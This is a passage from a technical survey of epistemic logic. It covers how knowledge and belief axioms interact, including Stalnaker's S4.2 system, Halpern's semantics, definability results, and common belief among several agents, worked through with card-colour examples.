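These examples are persuasive, but they do not refute axiom 5 on their own. We resist saying that Columbus knew of his ignorance because he was convinced that he was *not* ignorant, and that step is an instance of positive certainty. A computer scientist who drops positive certainty can reply that K describes the information an agent has, whatever the agent would say about it. For example, a process in a distributed system (one of several computers that exchange messages) knows φ if φ is true in every state of the whole system that is compatible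 with the process's own state. If φ fails in one of those states, the process does not know φ in any of them, so axiom 5 holds. Halpern notes that work on distributed systems and game theory routinely uses this notion of knowledge. The Columbus objection is therefore strong against S5 as an account of what people ordinarily mean by knowledge, but weak against it as an account of information.

Without axiom 5, an agent keeps most of its insight into its own ignorance. Given privileged access, ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ still holds, so an agent that is not convinced of φ can infer that it does not know φ. In the two-world model without axiom 5, for example, Ann knows that she does not know that the card is blue, because she is not convinced that it is blue. She lacks negative introspection only about propositions that she is convinced of but does not know.

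Removing axiom 5 does not prevent the collapse if another principle can replace it in the derivation. Wiśniewski uses ¬φ → K¬Kφ, meaning that if φ is false, the agent knows that it does not know φ. This is a version of the Brouwerian axiom, which corresponds to a symmetric relation. With the entailment property and axiom D, it yields BKφ → φ. Positive certainty then gives Bφ → φ for every φ. Substituting Kφ for φ gives BKφ → Kφ, and applying positive certainty again gives Bφ → Kφ. The derivation does not use axiom T.

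The new route is a danger mainly for logics of knowledge without positive introspection. S4 together with the Brouwerian axiom is S5, so anyone who keeps T and 4 but rejects axiom 5 must also reject the Brouwerian axiom. Wiśniewski leaves open whether all four of his principles are needed, but the models in the table show that they are. The Brouwerian axiom holds in the models without positive certainty, without the entailment property and without axiom D, because the knowledge relation in each is symmetric. It fails in the remaining model, where the other three principles hold.

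His philosophical conclusion, that we should allow for untrue items of knowledge to avoid the paradox, is less secure. We only have to allow for a falsehood that the agent, for all it knows, knows. In the two-world model without axiom 5, "the card is red" is such a falsehood at b, yet everything Ann knows there is true.

If we drop axiom 5, the logic of knowledge has to be weaker than S5. Lenzen thought it also had to be stronger than S4. He proposed S4.2, for reasons that depend on how far knowledge and belief can be defined in terms of each other.

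### Giving up the entailment property

To keep both S5 and positive certainty, we have to give up at least some instances of Kφ → Bφ. Lenzen would have rejected this because, in his view, claiming to know φ without being sure of it is as absurd as a woman claiming to be married to a bachelor.

Voorbraak's *The logic of objective knowledge and rational belief* (1990) gives up the general entailment property because it uses a different notion of knowledge. Objective knowledge, which even a thermostat can have, obeys S5, and rational belief obeys KD45. The combined systems keep positive certainty, and they keep the entailment property for formulas about the agent's own beliefs, but an agent can have objective knowledge of a fact about the world without believing it. The systems therefore allow the conflict that the bridge axioms were meant to prevent, in which a device or a person carries the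 information that the card is blue and is convinced that it is red. This is easy to accept if knowledge is information registered somewhere in a system, and much harder if it is something a person can rely on in reasoning.

Voorbraak did not think that objective knowledge was the only notion of knowledge. In *Generalized Kripke models for epistemic logic* (1991), he used it and rational belief to explain a third notion, justified true belief, and showed that its logic is S4.2, as Lenzen had conjectured. Defenders of S5 and S4.2 may therefore both be right, about different notions of knowledge.

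### Halpern's two sets of worlds

Halpern asked how much of the entailment property we have to give up if we want to keep S5 and positive certainty. His answer is that we can keep it for all objective formulas, those without knowledge or belief operators. The construction covers a single agent and starts from a pair of sets (W, W′). W is a non-empty set of worlds, each of which is an assignment of truth values to the atoms, and contains the worlds consistent with the agent's information. W′ is a non-empty part of W, to which the agent gives probability 1. The usual clauses are:

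- Kφ is true at a world in (W, W′) if and only if φ is true in (W, W′) at every world of W.
- Bφ is true at a world in (W, W′) if and only if φ is true in (W, W′) at every world of W′.

Such a pair works like one cell in a Kraus and Lehmann model, so their axioms hold but positive certainty can fail. Halpern keeps the pairs of sets and changes only the clause for belief:

- Bφ is true at a world in (W, W′) if and only if φ is true in **(W′, W′)** at every world of W′.

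So when we evaluate what the agent believes, we first discard the worlds outside W′. Inside the scope of B, knowledge then means truth throughout W′, and the agent takes its beliefs to be knowledge. In the two-world example, W contains r and b, while W′ contains only r. The two clauses give these results at b.

| Formula | Usual clause | Halpern's clause |
|---|---|---|
| B red | true | true |
| K red | false | false |
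| K¬K red | true | true |
| B¬K red | true | false |
| BK red | false | true |

Ann has a false belief, and she is certain that it is knowledge, as positive certainty requires. The formula K¬K red → B¬K red fails, and it is the instance of the entailment property that line 2 of the proof depends on.

The two clauses agree on any formula with no K inside the scope of a B, so the entailment property still holds for objective formulas and for combinations of belief formulas such as Bφ ∧ ¬Bψ. In an ordinary Kripke model, we could get the same effect by adding a copy of r in which Ann knows that the card is red, and letting her belief relation lead only to the copy. The copy matches r on every fact about the card, so she believes any such fact that she knows. But her knowledge relation does not lead from b to the copy, so the entailment property can fail for formulas about her own knowledge.

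Halpern proved that the following axioms, with modus ponens and necessitation for both operators, are sound and complete for the new semantics:

- all propositional tautologies
- S5 for K and KD45 for B
- Kφ → Bφ, only for objective φ
- Bφ → KBφ
- Bφ → BKφ (positive certainty)
- ¬Bφ → B¬Kφ (negative certainty: whoever is not convinced of φ is convinced that they do not know it)

With the full entailment property, negative certainty would not need its own axiom. An agent who does not believe φ believes that they do not believe it, and the entailment property would let them infer from this that they do not know φ. The restricted property allows this inference only for objective φ.

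The completeness proof first reduces every formula to an equivalent one without nested operators. In this logic BKφ is equivalent to Bφ, B¬Kφ to ¬Bφ, and KBφ to Bφ, and the reduction uses these and similar equivalences. It is then enough to build a model for each conjunction, consistent with the axioms, that asserts a fact α, knowledge of β and belief in γ, and denies some further knowledge and beliefs, where all the formulas involved are objective. In this model, W contains all assignments that make β true, and W′ contains those that make both β and γ true. The restricted entailment property is needed to ensure that an agent who knows β and believes γ also believes β ∧ γ.

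Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable in this logic is NP-complete. This means we can check a proposed solution in time polynomial in the formula's length, and the problem is as hard as any other whose solutions can be checked this quickly. The same is true of ordinary propositional logic, so adding the two operators does not put the problem in a harder class.

Aucher remarks that the restriction to objective formulas "looks a bit ad hoc at first sight", and thinks giving up axiom 5 is the most reasonable choice. Halpern's paper addresses this objection. The usual arguments for the entailment property, including Lenzen's, concern knowledge of ordinary facts. If knowledge is true, justified belief, plus perhaps something more, it entails belief, but it is unclear what would justify the belief that I do not know φ. Everyday language gives us little basis for intuitions about such formulas,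 so we should not extend the property to them without further argument.

The reply shows that the unrestricted property needs a separate defence. It does not make the failing case easier to accept, because Ann does more than fail to believe something she knows. She knows that she does not know the card is red, yet she is certain that she does know it. So even the weak principle Kφ → ¬B¬φ fails for formulas about her own knowledge. This makes sense if K represents what follows from an agent's information, as Halpern intends, but on that reading there was little reason to want positive certainty. Halpern offers the construction to show that Lenzen's argument does not rule out S5, not to recommend it over its rivals. He leans towards the usual clause for belief without positive certainty, which he expects to be the most useful in applications because it makes situations relatively easy to model.

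## Can belief be defined from knowledge, or knowledge from belief?

Without axiom 5, an agent can satisfy both the entailment property and positive certainty for every formula and still have false beliefs. Stalnaker (2006), in *On logics of knowledge and belief*, built a logic on these two principles. In it, Bφ is equivalent to a formula whose only modal operator is the knowledge operator, so belief can be defined from knowledge. Epistemologists have more often tried to define knowledge from belief, as true belief plus some further condition.

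### Stalnaker's system

The system starts from S4 for knowledge and adds five axioms:

- Bφ → ¬B¬φ (axiom D)
- Kφ → Bφ (entailment property)
- Bφ → KBφ (privileged access)
- ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ (an agent that does not believe something knows that it does not)
- Bφ → BKφ (positive certainty)

Stalnaker assumes nothing else about belief, not even axiom K. The formula ¬K¬Kφ means that, for all the agent knows, it knows φ. The axioms make this equivalent to believing φ:

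1. Bφ → BKφ (positive certainty)
2. BKφ → ¬B¬Kφ (axiom D, applied to Kφ)
3. ¬B¬Kφ → ¬K¬Kφ (entailment property for ¬Kφ, by contraposition)
4. Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ (from 1, 2 and 3)
5. ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ (axiom)
6. K¬Bφ → K¬Kφ (the entailment property makes ¬Bφ → ¬Kφ a theorem, so the agent knows it)
7. ¬K¬Kφ → Bφ (from 5 and 6, by contraposition)

Aucher puts both halves of the equivalence into words. Line 4 means that nobody is convinced of something they know they do not know. Line 7 means that anyone who thinks φ might be false knows that they do not know φ. With the equivalence, adding axiom 5 collapses belief into knowledge, because axiom 5 amounts to ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ and so Bφ implies Kφ.

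Belief in this system obeys KD45. Axiom D is assumed, and axioms 4 and 5 follow as they did in Kraus and Lehmann's system. Necessitation for B follows from necessitation for K. Axiom K for belief is harder to derive, and the main step is to show that an agent who believes φ and believes ψ also believes φ ∧ ψ.

Suppose the agent believes both φ and ψ at a world x. By positive certainty it believes Kφ, so by the equivalence its knowledge relation leads from x to some world y where KKφ is true. At x the agent knows that it believes ψ, so Bψ is true at y. The relation therefore leads from y to some world z where Kψ is true. Kφ is also true at z, because KKφ is true at y. So the agent knows φ ∧ ψ at z, and hence believes it at y. If the agent did not believe φ ∧ ψ at x, it would know this at x, and so would not believe φ ∧ ψ at y, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore believes φ ∧ ψ at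 x.

Klein, Roy and Gratzl, in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, show that Stalnaker's system proves nothing about belief beyond KD45, because S4 and all five of his axioms hold when B is any KD45 operator and Kφ abbreviates φ ∧ Bφ. They also show that privileged access is redundant. From Bφ, positive certainty gives BKφ, and axiom D then gives ¬B¬Kφ. By the equivalence of Bφ and ¬K¬Kφ, this is equivalent to K¬K¬Kφ, and so to KBφ.

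The logic of knowledge, by contrast, is stronger than S4. Replacing B with ¬K¬K in axiom D gives ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ, which S4 does not prove. S4 with this formula added is S4.2. The formula corresponds to a convergent relation, in which, if x leads to y and to z, then y and z both lead to some common world. S4.2 and the equivalence of B with ¬K¬K together prove all five of Stalnaker's axioms, so they axiomatize the same system.

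### An ordered card example

Ann's original knowledge relation satisfied axiom 5, so the card example needs a new relation. Suppose that what she knows depends on the colour of the card.

| World | Ann's knowledge leads to | What she knows about the colour | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | r | It is red | It is red |
| w | w, r | It is not blue | It is red |
| b (actual) | b, w, r | Only that it is one of the three | It is red |

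We can think of the relation as ordering the worlds by how far they are from what Ann is convinced of. The further away the actual world is, the less she knows. The relation is reflexive and transitive, and it is convergent because every world leads to r.

The last column follows from the equivalence. Every world leads to r, and r leads only to itself. If φ is true at r, Ann knows φ at r, so ¬K¬Kφ is true at every world. If φ is false at r, she does not know φ at any world, so ¬K¬Kφ is false at every world. She therefore believes at every world exactly what is true at r, as in the original example. Unlike in that example, she also believes at b that she *knows* the card is red, as she does in the two-world model without axiom 5.

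The model also separates knowledge from true belief. At b, Ann correctly believes that the card is not white, but she does not know it, because b leads to w. She believes this only because she is convinced that the card is red, when the card is actually blue.

Edmund Gettier published two cases with this structure in 1963, in a three-page paper against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief in the disjunction is true and justified, but intuitively he does not know it. Ann's belief that the card is red or blue has the same problem, because she too inferred a true disjunction from its false disjunct.

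### Lenzen's hierarchy

In 1979 Lenzen identified S4.4 as the logic of knowledge that suits someone who thinks every true conviction is knowledge. S4.4 adds the axiom φ → (¬K¬Kφ → Kφ) to S4. Given the equivalence Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ, the axiom means that if φ is true and the agent is convinced of it, the agent knows it. Lenzen proved that KD45 with the definition Kφ ↔ φ ∧ Bφ has the same theorems as S4.4 with the definition Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ, so either operator can be taken as basic and the other defined from it.

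Deleting the arrow from b to w turns the ordered card model into a model of S4.4. Ann's beliefs stay the same, but her knowledge arrows from b now lead only to b and r, so at b she "knows" that the card is not white.

Lenzen rejected this result. Someone who is convinced that they will win Saturday's lottery because a fortune-teller told them so does not know it, even if they do win. Requiring good reasons would exclude this case but not Smith's, since Smith had good reasons. S4.4 counts both of them as knowing. If we accept that either of them does not know, S4.4 is too strong as a logic of knowledge.

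Weaker logics correspond to the views of people who count true conviction as knowledge only for some formulas. These people all accept that someone who is convinced of φ is never convinced that they do not know φ.

| Logic | Formula added to S4 | Where true conviction counts as knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| S4.2 | ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ | Formulas purely about the agent's own beliefs; of those purely about its own knowledge, only the forms Kφ and ¬Kφ |
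| S4.3.2 | K(Kφ → ψ) ∨ (¬K¬Kψ → φ) | All formulas purely about the agent's own beliefs or purely about its own knowledge |
| S4.4 | φ → (¬K¬Kφ → Kφ) | All formulas |

The word "purely" matters because accepting the principle for every formula that merely contains a belief operator would imply the general principle. Suppose φ is true and the agent is convinced of it. Then ¬φ → Bφ and ¬φ → ¬Bφ are both true, and the agent is convinced of both. By the principle it knows both, and since they jointly entail φ, it knows φ.

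Lenzen chose S4.2 over the stronger S4.3.2, which requires agents who do not know φ, but are convinced that they know ψ, to know the conditional "if I know φ, I know ψ". He saw no reason for this, since such agents may not know that they lack knowledge of φ and may be wrong about ψ. In the ordered card model, for example, Ann does not know at b that the card is not blue, and she is convinced that she knows it is red. But she does not know that if she knows it is not blue, she knows it is red, because at w she knows it is not blue but does not know it is red.

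Hintikka thought that the logic of real knowledge is exactly S4. Lenzen's result counts against this if we accept his principles about conviction. S4.2 is the weakest extension of S4 in which ¬K¬K behaves like conviction, because axiom D for belief is equivalent to the characteristic axiom of S4.2 when belief is defined as ¬K¬K.

Lenzen also considered the only logic strictly between S4.4 and S5. It requires that if φ and ψ are both true and the agent thinks each possible, the agent also thinks their conjunction possible. In his counterexample, Hans is convinced that all swans are white. His friend Max has bought a black swan, but Hans hears only that Max has bought a bird. Hans thinks that the bird may be black, since it may be a raven, and that it may be a swan, but he rules out a black swan.

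### Three senses of "definable"

Lenzen's theorem about S4.4 seems to show that we can define knowledge from belief, if only in a way that Gettier's cases discredit. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, separated three things that this could mean:

- **Explicit definition.** The logic has a theorem Kp ↔ δ, where δ does not contain K.
- **Implicit definition.** Two models of the logic that agree on the worlds, the atoms and belief must also agree on knowledge.
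- **Reduction.** If we add some formula Kp ↔ δ, where δ does not contain K, to the logic of belief, we can prove every theorem of the combined logic, and no new theorems about belief alone.

An explicit definition is a consequence of the axioms, whereas a reduction starts with a definition and derives the axioms from it. Philosophers who define knowledge as justified true belief want something closer to a reduction, since they hope to recover the properties of knowledge from the definition.

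Without the condition about new theorems, Kφ ↔ Bφ ∨ (φ ∧ B¬φ) would count as a reduction of S5 knowledge, but it works only by turning belief into S5 knowledge, which makes false beliefs impossible.

Beth's theorem of 1953 shows that in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", a symbol has an explicit definition exactly when it has an implicit one. This equivalence fails for logics with several operators like K and B. The companion paper, *On Definability in Multimodal Logic* (2009), proves that an operator in these logics has an explicit definition exactly when it has an implicit definition and is also reducible. The results below assume KD45 for belief and Hintikka's two bridge axioms, but not positive certainty.

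| Logic of knowledge | Explicit definition from belief? | Implicit definition from belief? | Reducible to belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | No | Yes | No |
| S4.4 | No | No | Yes, as true belief |

The "no" for explicit definition extends to every logic weaker than S5, and the whole S4.4 row extends to every logic weaker than S4.4.

If knowledge satisfies S5, the belief relation determines the knowledge relation. Two worlds are in the same cell of the knowledge partition exactly when the belief relation leads from both of them to some common world. If it leads from x and from y to z, then by the entailment property x and y are both in the same cell as z, and so in the same cell as each other. Conversely, if x and y are in the same cell, axiom D provides a world z to which the belief relation leads from y, and by privileged access it also leads from x to z.

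But no formula in the language of belief can express the knowledge that belief determines. Take three worlds x, y and z, where the belief relation leads from x to x, and from y and z to y. The knowledge cells are {x} and {y, z}, and every atom is true at x and y and false at z. The same atoms are true at x and y, and each world leads only to itself, so the same formulas built from atoms and B are true at both. Yet Kp is true at x and false at y, because at y the agent cannot exclude z, where p is false. So S5 knowledge has an implicit definition but no explicit one, and by the companion paper's theorem it is not reducible either.

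Under S4.4, an agent's beliefs do not determine what she knows. In the original card model, Ann's knowledge relation links every world to all three worlds, so it satisfies S5 and therefore S4.4. The ordered model with one arrow deleted also satisfies S4.4, and Ann has the same beliefs in both models. But in the second model, unlike the first, she knows at b that the card is not white.

Halpern and colleagues found that knowledge does not define belief, explicitly or implicitly, even if knowledge satisfies S5. If all three colours are in one cell, the cell does not determine whether Ann believes red or white. In Stalnaker's system, the theorem Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ does define belief explicitly. The two results are compatible because his system includes positive certainty and Hintikka's axioms do not. Stalnaker's system does not define knowledge from belief, since deleting the arrow from b to w changes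 what Ann knows without changing her beliefs or violating any of his axioms.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that the axioms of S4.4 and every weaker logic, including S4 and S4.2, do not express what distinguishes knowledge from a lucky guess, because defining knowledge as true belief yields all of them. For the same reason, they doubt the usual explanation of why axiom 5 fails, that agents can wrongly believe they know something. If knowledge is true belief, wrongly believing that one knows φ is the same as wrongly believing φ.

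The charge is fair against S4.4 but needs qualifying for S4.2. The ordered card model satisfies S4.2 and contains a true belief that is not knowledge, so S4.2 allows for Gettier cases, although its axioms do not explain them. Halpern and colleagues suggest an alternative, in which a belief in φ involves luck if the logic allows the agent to believe φ when φ is false. An S5 knowledge operator is then a KD45 belief operator for which luck is impossible. But this rules out luck by ruling out false beliefs, so the operator no longer describes agents like Ann, who can be wrong.

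Halpern and colleagues prove that S5 knowledge is not reducible to belief combined with a justification operator if no axiom connects the two and the axioms for justification are no stronger than S5. Defining S5 knowledge as justified true belief would therefore require an account of how justification constrains what people believe.

### Without positive introspection

Stalnaker accepted axiom 4, Kφ → KKφ, only provisionally. According to Aucher, internalists in epistemology tend to accept it and externalists tend to reject it. Internalists hold that whatever makes a belief knowledge must be accessible to the knower, which externalists deny.

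Timothy Williamson gave the best-known argument against axiom 4 in 2000. It concerns inexact knowledge, such as what someone learns about a tree's height by seeing the tree from a distance. Suppose the observer cannot distinguish heights that differ by an inch. Then if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, she does not know that it is not i inches tall. So if she knows that it is not i inches tall, it is not i + 1 inches tall either. Suppose also that she knows this margin-for-error principle.

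1. She knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By axiom 4, she knows that she knows this.
3. By the margin principle and axiom K, she knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
4. By repeating steps 2 and 3, she comes to know that it is not 2 inches tall, not 3 inches tall, and so on, until she "knows" that it does not have its actual height.

This contradicts axiom T, so one of the assumptions must be rejected. Williamson rejects axiom 4. Someone who keeps axiom 4 could instead deny that people know every consequence of what they know, or that the observer can know the margin principle in full. Aucher finds the argument persuasive, but points to a reply by Bonnay and Égré (2008), who change the truth clause for nested operators so that axiom 4 holds even when the knowledge relation is not transitive.

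Stalnaker's system can be formulated either with his five axioms or with the formula ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ and the definition Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ. The two formulations are no longer equivalent without axiom 4, which Klein, Roy and Gratzl removed from both. With the five axioms, the logic of belief is still exactly KD45, since the derivations above of the equivalence and of KD45 don't use axiom 4. With the formula and the definition, belief loses both kinds of introspection, and an agent can believe φ and believe ψ without believing φ ∧ ψ.

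The tree shows how this happens. Suppose that it is 100 inches tall and that, whatever its height, the observer can rule out every height except the true one and those one inch above and below. If the tree were 99 inches tall, she would know that it was between 98 and 100. If it were 101 inches tall, she would know that it was between 100 and 102. She can rule out neither 99 nor 101, so under the definition she believes both that the height is between 98 and 100 and that it is between 100 and 102. She does not believe the conjunction, that it is exactly 100, because she would not know this at any height.

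Positive certainty fails too, because she would know that the height is between 98 and 100 only if it were exactly 99, and she does not believe that it is 99. The tree model therefore cannot satisfy all five of Stalnaker's axioms, whatever we take her beliefs to be, because the axioms entail the definition. To accommodate Williamson's example, we must drop axiom 4 and also some of the principles that link belief to knowledge.

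Under this weaker notion of belief, the agent still believes every theorem and everything that follows from any single one of its beliefs, and it never believes both φ and ¬φ. It also never believes a "Moore sentence", φ ∧ ¬Bφ, such as "it is raining and I do not believe it". To believe one, the agent would have to consider it possible that it knows φ ∧ ¬Bφ. But in any world where it knew this, it would know φ and so believe φ, while by axiom T it would not believe φ. Klein, Roy and Gratzl found that the complete logic of this kind of belief needs an infinite series of increasingly complex conditions of this type.

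They also asked whether this belief could be confidence above some threshold, which would explain the failure for conjunctions, but it cannot. Suppose a company will hire two of n candidates. The logic allows an agent to believe of each candidate that she will be hired, because any two of these beliefs can be true together. But the candidates' probabilities of being hired must add up to 2, so at least one of them is no higher than 2/n. With 100 candidates, the agent would believe something it considers at most 2% likely. This belief operator has a clear logic, but it is hard to say what state of mind it describes.

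### What one knows and what one could know

Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, object to a different part of Stalnaker's system. They argue that his axioms seem plausible together only because "know" changes meaning between them. The entailment property, Kφ → Bφ, is plausible if people know whatever the evidence they have guarantees. For example, someone who has measured her height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch, knows and therefore believes that she is under 6 feet tall. But positive certainty, Bφ → BKφ, is not plausible on that reading, because people can be certain of something without being certain that they already have conclusive evidence for it. It becomes plausible if "know" means that such evidence exists, whether or not they have it.

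Their logic therefore has three operators. K is knowledge from the evidence the agent already has, and satisfies S5. □ now means that the agent could come to know something, and satisfies S4. B is belief, and satisfies KD45. Positive certainty becomes Bφ → B□φ, which amounts to a rule of responsible belief, under which agents believe only what they think they could come to know.

In the models, pieces of evidence are sets of worlds that form a topology, so combining two compatible pieces gives another piece of evidence. The agent's current evidence is one of these sets, and Kφ is true if φ is true throughout it. □φ is true at a world if some evidence that is true there, combined with the current evidence, guarantees φ.

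Belief is again definable, but only with two additional principles. Under "weak factivity", agents never believe something that they could come to know is false (Bφ → ¬□¬φ). Under "confident belief", they believe, of any φ, that they could come to know either φ or that φ is not knowable (B(□φ ∨ □¬□φ)). Belief can then be defined by Bφ ↔ K¬□¬□φ, so an agent believes φ exactly when it knows that it could never find out that φ is unknowable. From left to right, Bφ gives B□φ, and weak factivity then gives ¬□¬□φ. Since the agent knows that it believes φ, it also knows ¬□¬□φ. From right to left, an agent who knows ¬□¬□φ also believes it. Together with confident belief, this gives B□φ, and so Bφ.

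This framework combines the two earlier card models. The evidence Ann already has leaves all three colours open, as in the original model, and the ordered relation now represents what she could come to know. The sets that count as evidence are {r}, {w, r} and {b, w, r}. At b, Ann believes that the card is red and that she could come to know this, but she does not believe that she already knows it. Her knowledge satisfies S5 and she has a false belief, but belief does not collapse into knowledge, because the two principles that caused the collapse now concern different operators. This seems better than restricting the entailment property to objective formulas, since it explains why both principles looked right.

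### Agents with limited concepts

Stalnaker's definition of belief in φ as ¬K¬Kφ depends on logical omniscience more than his axioms suggest. Suppose that Sam has never heard of the planet Rigel 7. On a more realistic notion of knowledge, he knows nothing about it, not even that he does not know that it has rings. Then ¬K¬Kφ is true when φ is "Rigel 7 has rings", so by the definition Sam believes that it has rings. By the same reasoning, he also believes that it has no rings.

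A 2023 version of the system avoids this. It is hyperintensional, meaning it can distinguish sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds. Each sentence has a topic, and an agent knows something only if it has grasped the topic. The system applies the same condition to what is possible for the agent, so "φ is possible for Sam" now means more than that he does not know ¬φ. Belief is still the possibility of knowledge, but Sam must have the concepts that the belief involves.

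Stalnaker's additional axioms all still hold, except that ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ now requires the agent to have grasped the topic of φ. The logic is sound and complete for reflexive, transitive and convergent models with topics. Agents no longer know or believe every theorem, because they may lack the concepts involved. The logic does not model limited reasoning, however, so agents still know every a priori consequence of what they know, provided they have grasped its topic.

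### A computer-checked proof

The claim that S4.2 is complete for reflexive, transitive and convergent relations appears in many books and papers without a detailed proof. Gamboa Guzman and Rozier (2024), in *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL*, gave a detailed proof and checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their result covers any finite or countably infinite number of agents, each with its own knowledge operator K_a.

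Convergence was the main difficulty. Reflexivity and transitivity constrain worlds already in the model, but convergence requires another world to exist. The usual completeness proof builds a model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas. For convergence, the proof must show that if x leads to y and to z, the formulas the agent knows at y are consistent with those it knows at z, so that some world contains them all. The characteristic axiom of S4.2 guarantees this.

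The formal proof covers only formulas about knowledge, because Gamboa Guzman and Rozier built on an existing Isabelle theory that has no belief operator. They rely on the equivalence of B_a φ and ¬K_a ¬K_a φ to extend the result to belief, but they did not formalise its derivation. Formalising it would have meant developing a new theory almost from scratch.

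## What do agents know and believe about one another?

Each axiom linking knowledge to belief applies to one agent at a time. These axioms stop Ann from believing what she knows to be false, but not from disagreeing with Bob. They limit her opinions about him only because they are theorems, so by necessitation she knows and believes that they hold for him too.

### Clashes between agents

In the original card model, the actual world is b. Bob has seen that the card is blue, and Ann is convinced that it is red.

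| Combination | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K_Ann blue ∧ B_Ann ¬blue | No | The entailment property and axiom D |
| K_Bob blue ∧ K_Ann ¬blue | No | By axiom T, the card would be both blue and not blue |
| K_Bob blue ∧ B_Ann ¬blue | Yes | True at b |
| B_Ann K_Bob red ∧ B_Ann ¬red | No | Ann believes that whatever Bob knows is true |
| B_Ann B_Bob red ∧ B_Ann ¬red | Yes | Ann may think that Bob is wrong |
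| K_Bob B_Ann red ∧ K_Bob ¬red | Yes | True at b |

Because Ann wrongly believes that the card is red, she also wrongly believes that Bob knows it is red. At every world of the model, if the card is red, Bob knows that it is, so Ann believes red → K_Bob red. Since she also believes red, by axiom K she believes K_Bob red.

At b, Bob knows that Ann believes he knows the card is red, so K_Bob B_Ann K_Bob red is true there. This is because his knowledge relation leads from b only to b, Ann's belief relation leads from b only to r, and his knowledge relation leads from r only to r, where the card is red. For a similar reason, B_Ann B_Bob (red ∧ B_Ann red) is true at b, so Ann believes that Bob thinks she is right. In fact, he knows that she is wrong, which is expressed by K_Bob (¬red ∧ B_Ann red). Ann could not believe this about herself, because an agent that satisfies KD45 never believes that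 one of its own present beliefs is false.

### Common knowledge and common belief

Kraus and Lehmann's full system includes the single-agent axioms and also has operators for groups. E_K φ means "everybody knows φ", which for Ann and Bob is K_Ann φ ∧ K_Bob φ, and E_B φ means "everybody believes φ". Common knowledge of φ, C_K φ, means that everybody knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Common belief, C_B φ, is defined the same way, with "believes" in place of "knows". In a model, C_B φ is true at a world x if φ is true at every world reachable from x by one or more belief arrows, whichever agents the arrows belong to. The condition for C_K φ is the same, but with knowledge arrows.

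The definitions are infinitely long, but a few axioms capture them. In the present notation they amount to the following.

| | Common knowledge | Common belief |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point axiom | C_K φ → φ ∧ E_K C_K φ | C_B φ → E_B (φ ∧ C_B φ) |
| Induction axiom | C_K (φ → E_K φ) → (φ → C_K φ) | C_B (φ → E_B φ) → (E_B φ → C_B φ) |

By the fixed-point axiom for belief, if φ is common belief, then everybody believes φ and believes that φ is common belief. By the induction axiom, φ is common belief if everybody believes φ and it is common belief that if φ is true, everybody believes it. Under these conditions, φ is true at every world one step away, so everybody believes φ there, so φ is true at every world two steps away, and so on.

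The two columns differ only in that knowledge arrows are reflexive, while belief arrows need not lead back to the actual world. C_K φ therefore implies φ, but a common belief can be false. Suppose that Bob has not looked at the card either, and that at all three worlds he and Ann are both convinced that it is red. Every belief arrow then leads to r, so it is common belief at b that the card is red, although it is blue.

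A common belief can also be true without being common knowledge. In the original model, where Bob has looked, suppose that the actual world is r. All belief arrows from r lead back to r, so Ann and Bob have a true common belief that the card is red. But Ann does not know that the card is red, since her knowledge is compatible with all three colours. She also does not know that they commonly believe it, since at b Bob would believe something else. A group can therefore have a common belief without common knowledge that it has it, whereas an individual always knows what it believes.

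The philosopher David Lewis introduced the notion as "common knowledge" in *Convention* (1969), but Kraus and Lehmann think he was describing common belief. His account starts from a public state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe something, and reason to believe that the others have the same reason. People can have good reason to believe something false, so these conditions do not guarantee knowledge. A convention also seems to need only common belief, since drivers who all expect one another to keep left will keep left.

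Common knowledge is also hard to attain. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge*, by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, shows that the computers in a practical distributed system cannot, strictly speaking, attain it. If messages can get lost, the sender of a message needs a confirmation, the sender of the confirmation needs another, and no finite number of confirmations is enough. Common belief is easier to reach and sometimes easy to calculate. In the planning framework of *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024), an agent's perspective on a history gives each variable its real value if the agent can see it, and otherwise the value it had before. The procedure for finding a group's common belief applies every agent's perspective to every perspective found so far, until no new ones appear. With v variables and n moments there are at most 2^(v × n) perspectives, so the procedure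 always ends.

### The logic of common belief

Common belief in that framework satisfies axioms D and 4, as it does among KD45 agents in general, but it need not satisfy axiom 5. For example, at world b of the original card model, Ann and Bob do not commonly believe that the card is red, since Bob believes that it is blue. But they do not commonly believe that they lack this common belief, because Ann believes that they have it.

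Logicians already knew that common belief among KD45 agents satisfies C_B (C_B φ → φ) as well as D and 4. The formula means "it is common belief that whatever is common belief is true". This is because if a KD45 belief arrow leads from x to y, the same agent has an arrow from y to y, so every world that the group can reach also reaches itself. They did not know whether adding this principle completed the list of axioms for common belief. The logician Andreas Herzig, who reportedly called this the most important open problem in epistemic logic, conjectured that it does.

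Ågotnes (2026), in *Common Belief Revisited*, showed that the logic of common belief depends on the number of agents. Say that φ is open to a group if ¬φ is not common belief. For two agents, if φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are all open, then it is also open that two of them are open together. Three paths lead from the actual world to worlds where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are true, respectively. Since there are only two agents, at least two of the paths must begin with an arrow of the same agent. That agent's relation is Euclidean, so the world at the end of one of these arrows leads to the world at the end of the other, and from it one can reach a world where each of the two formulas is true.

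The principle fails with three agents. Suppose Ann is convinced that the card is red, Bob that it is white and Cath that it is blue, and each is convinced that all three agree. Each colour is possible according to one of the agents, but after one step along any arrow only one colour remains possible.

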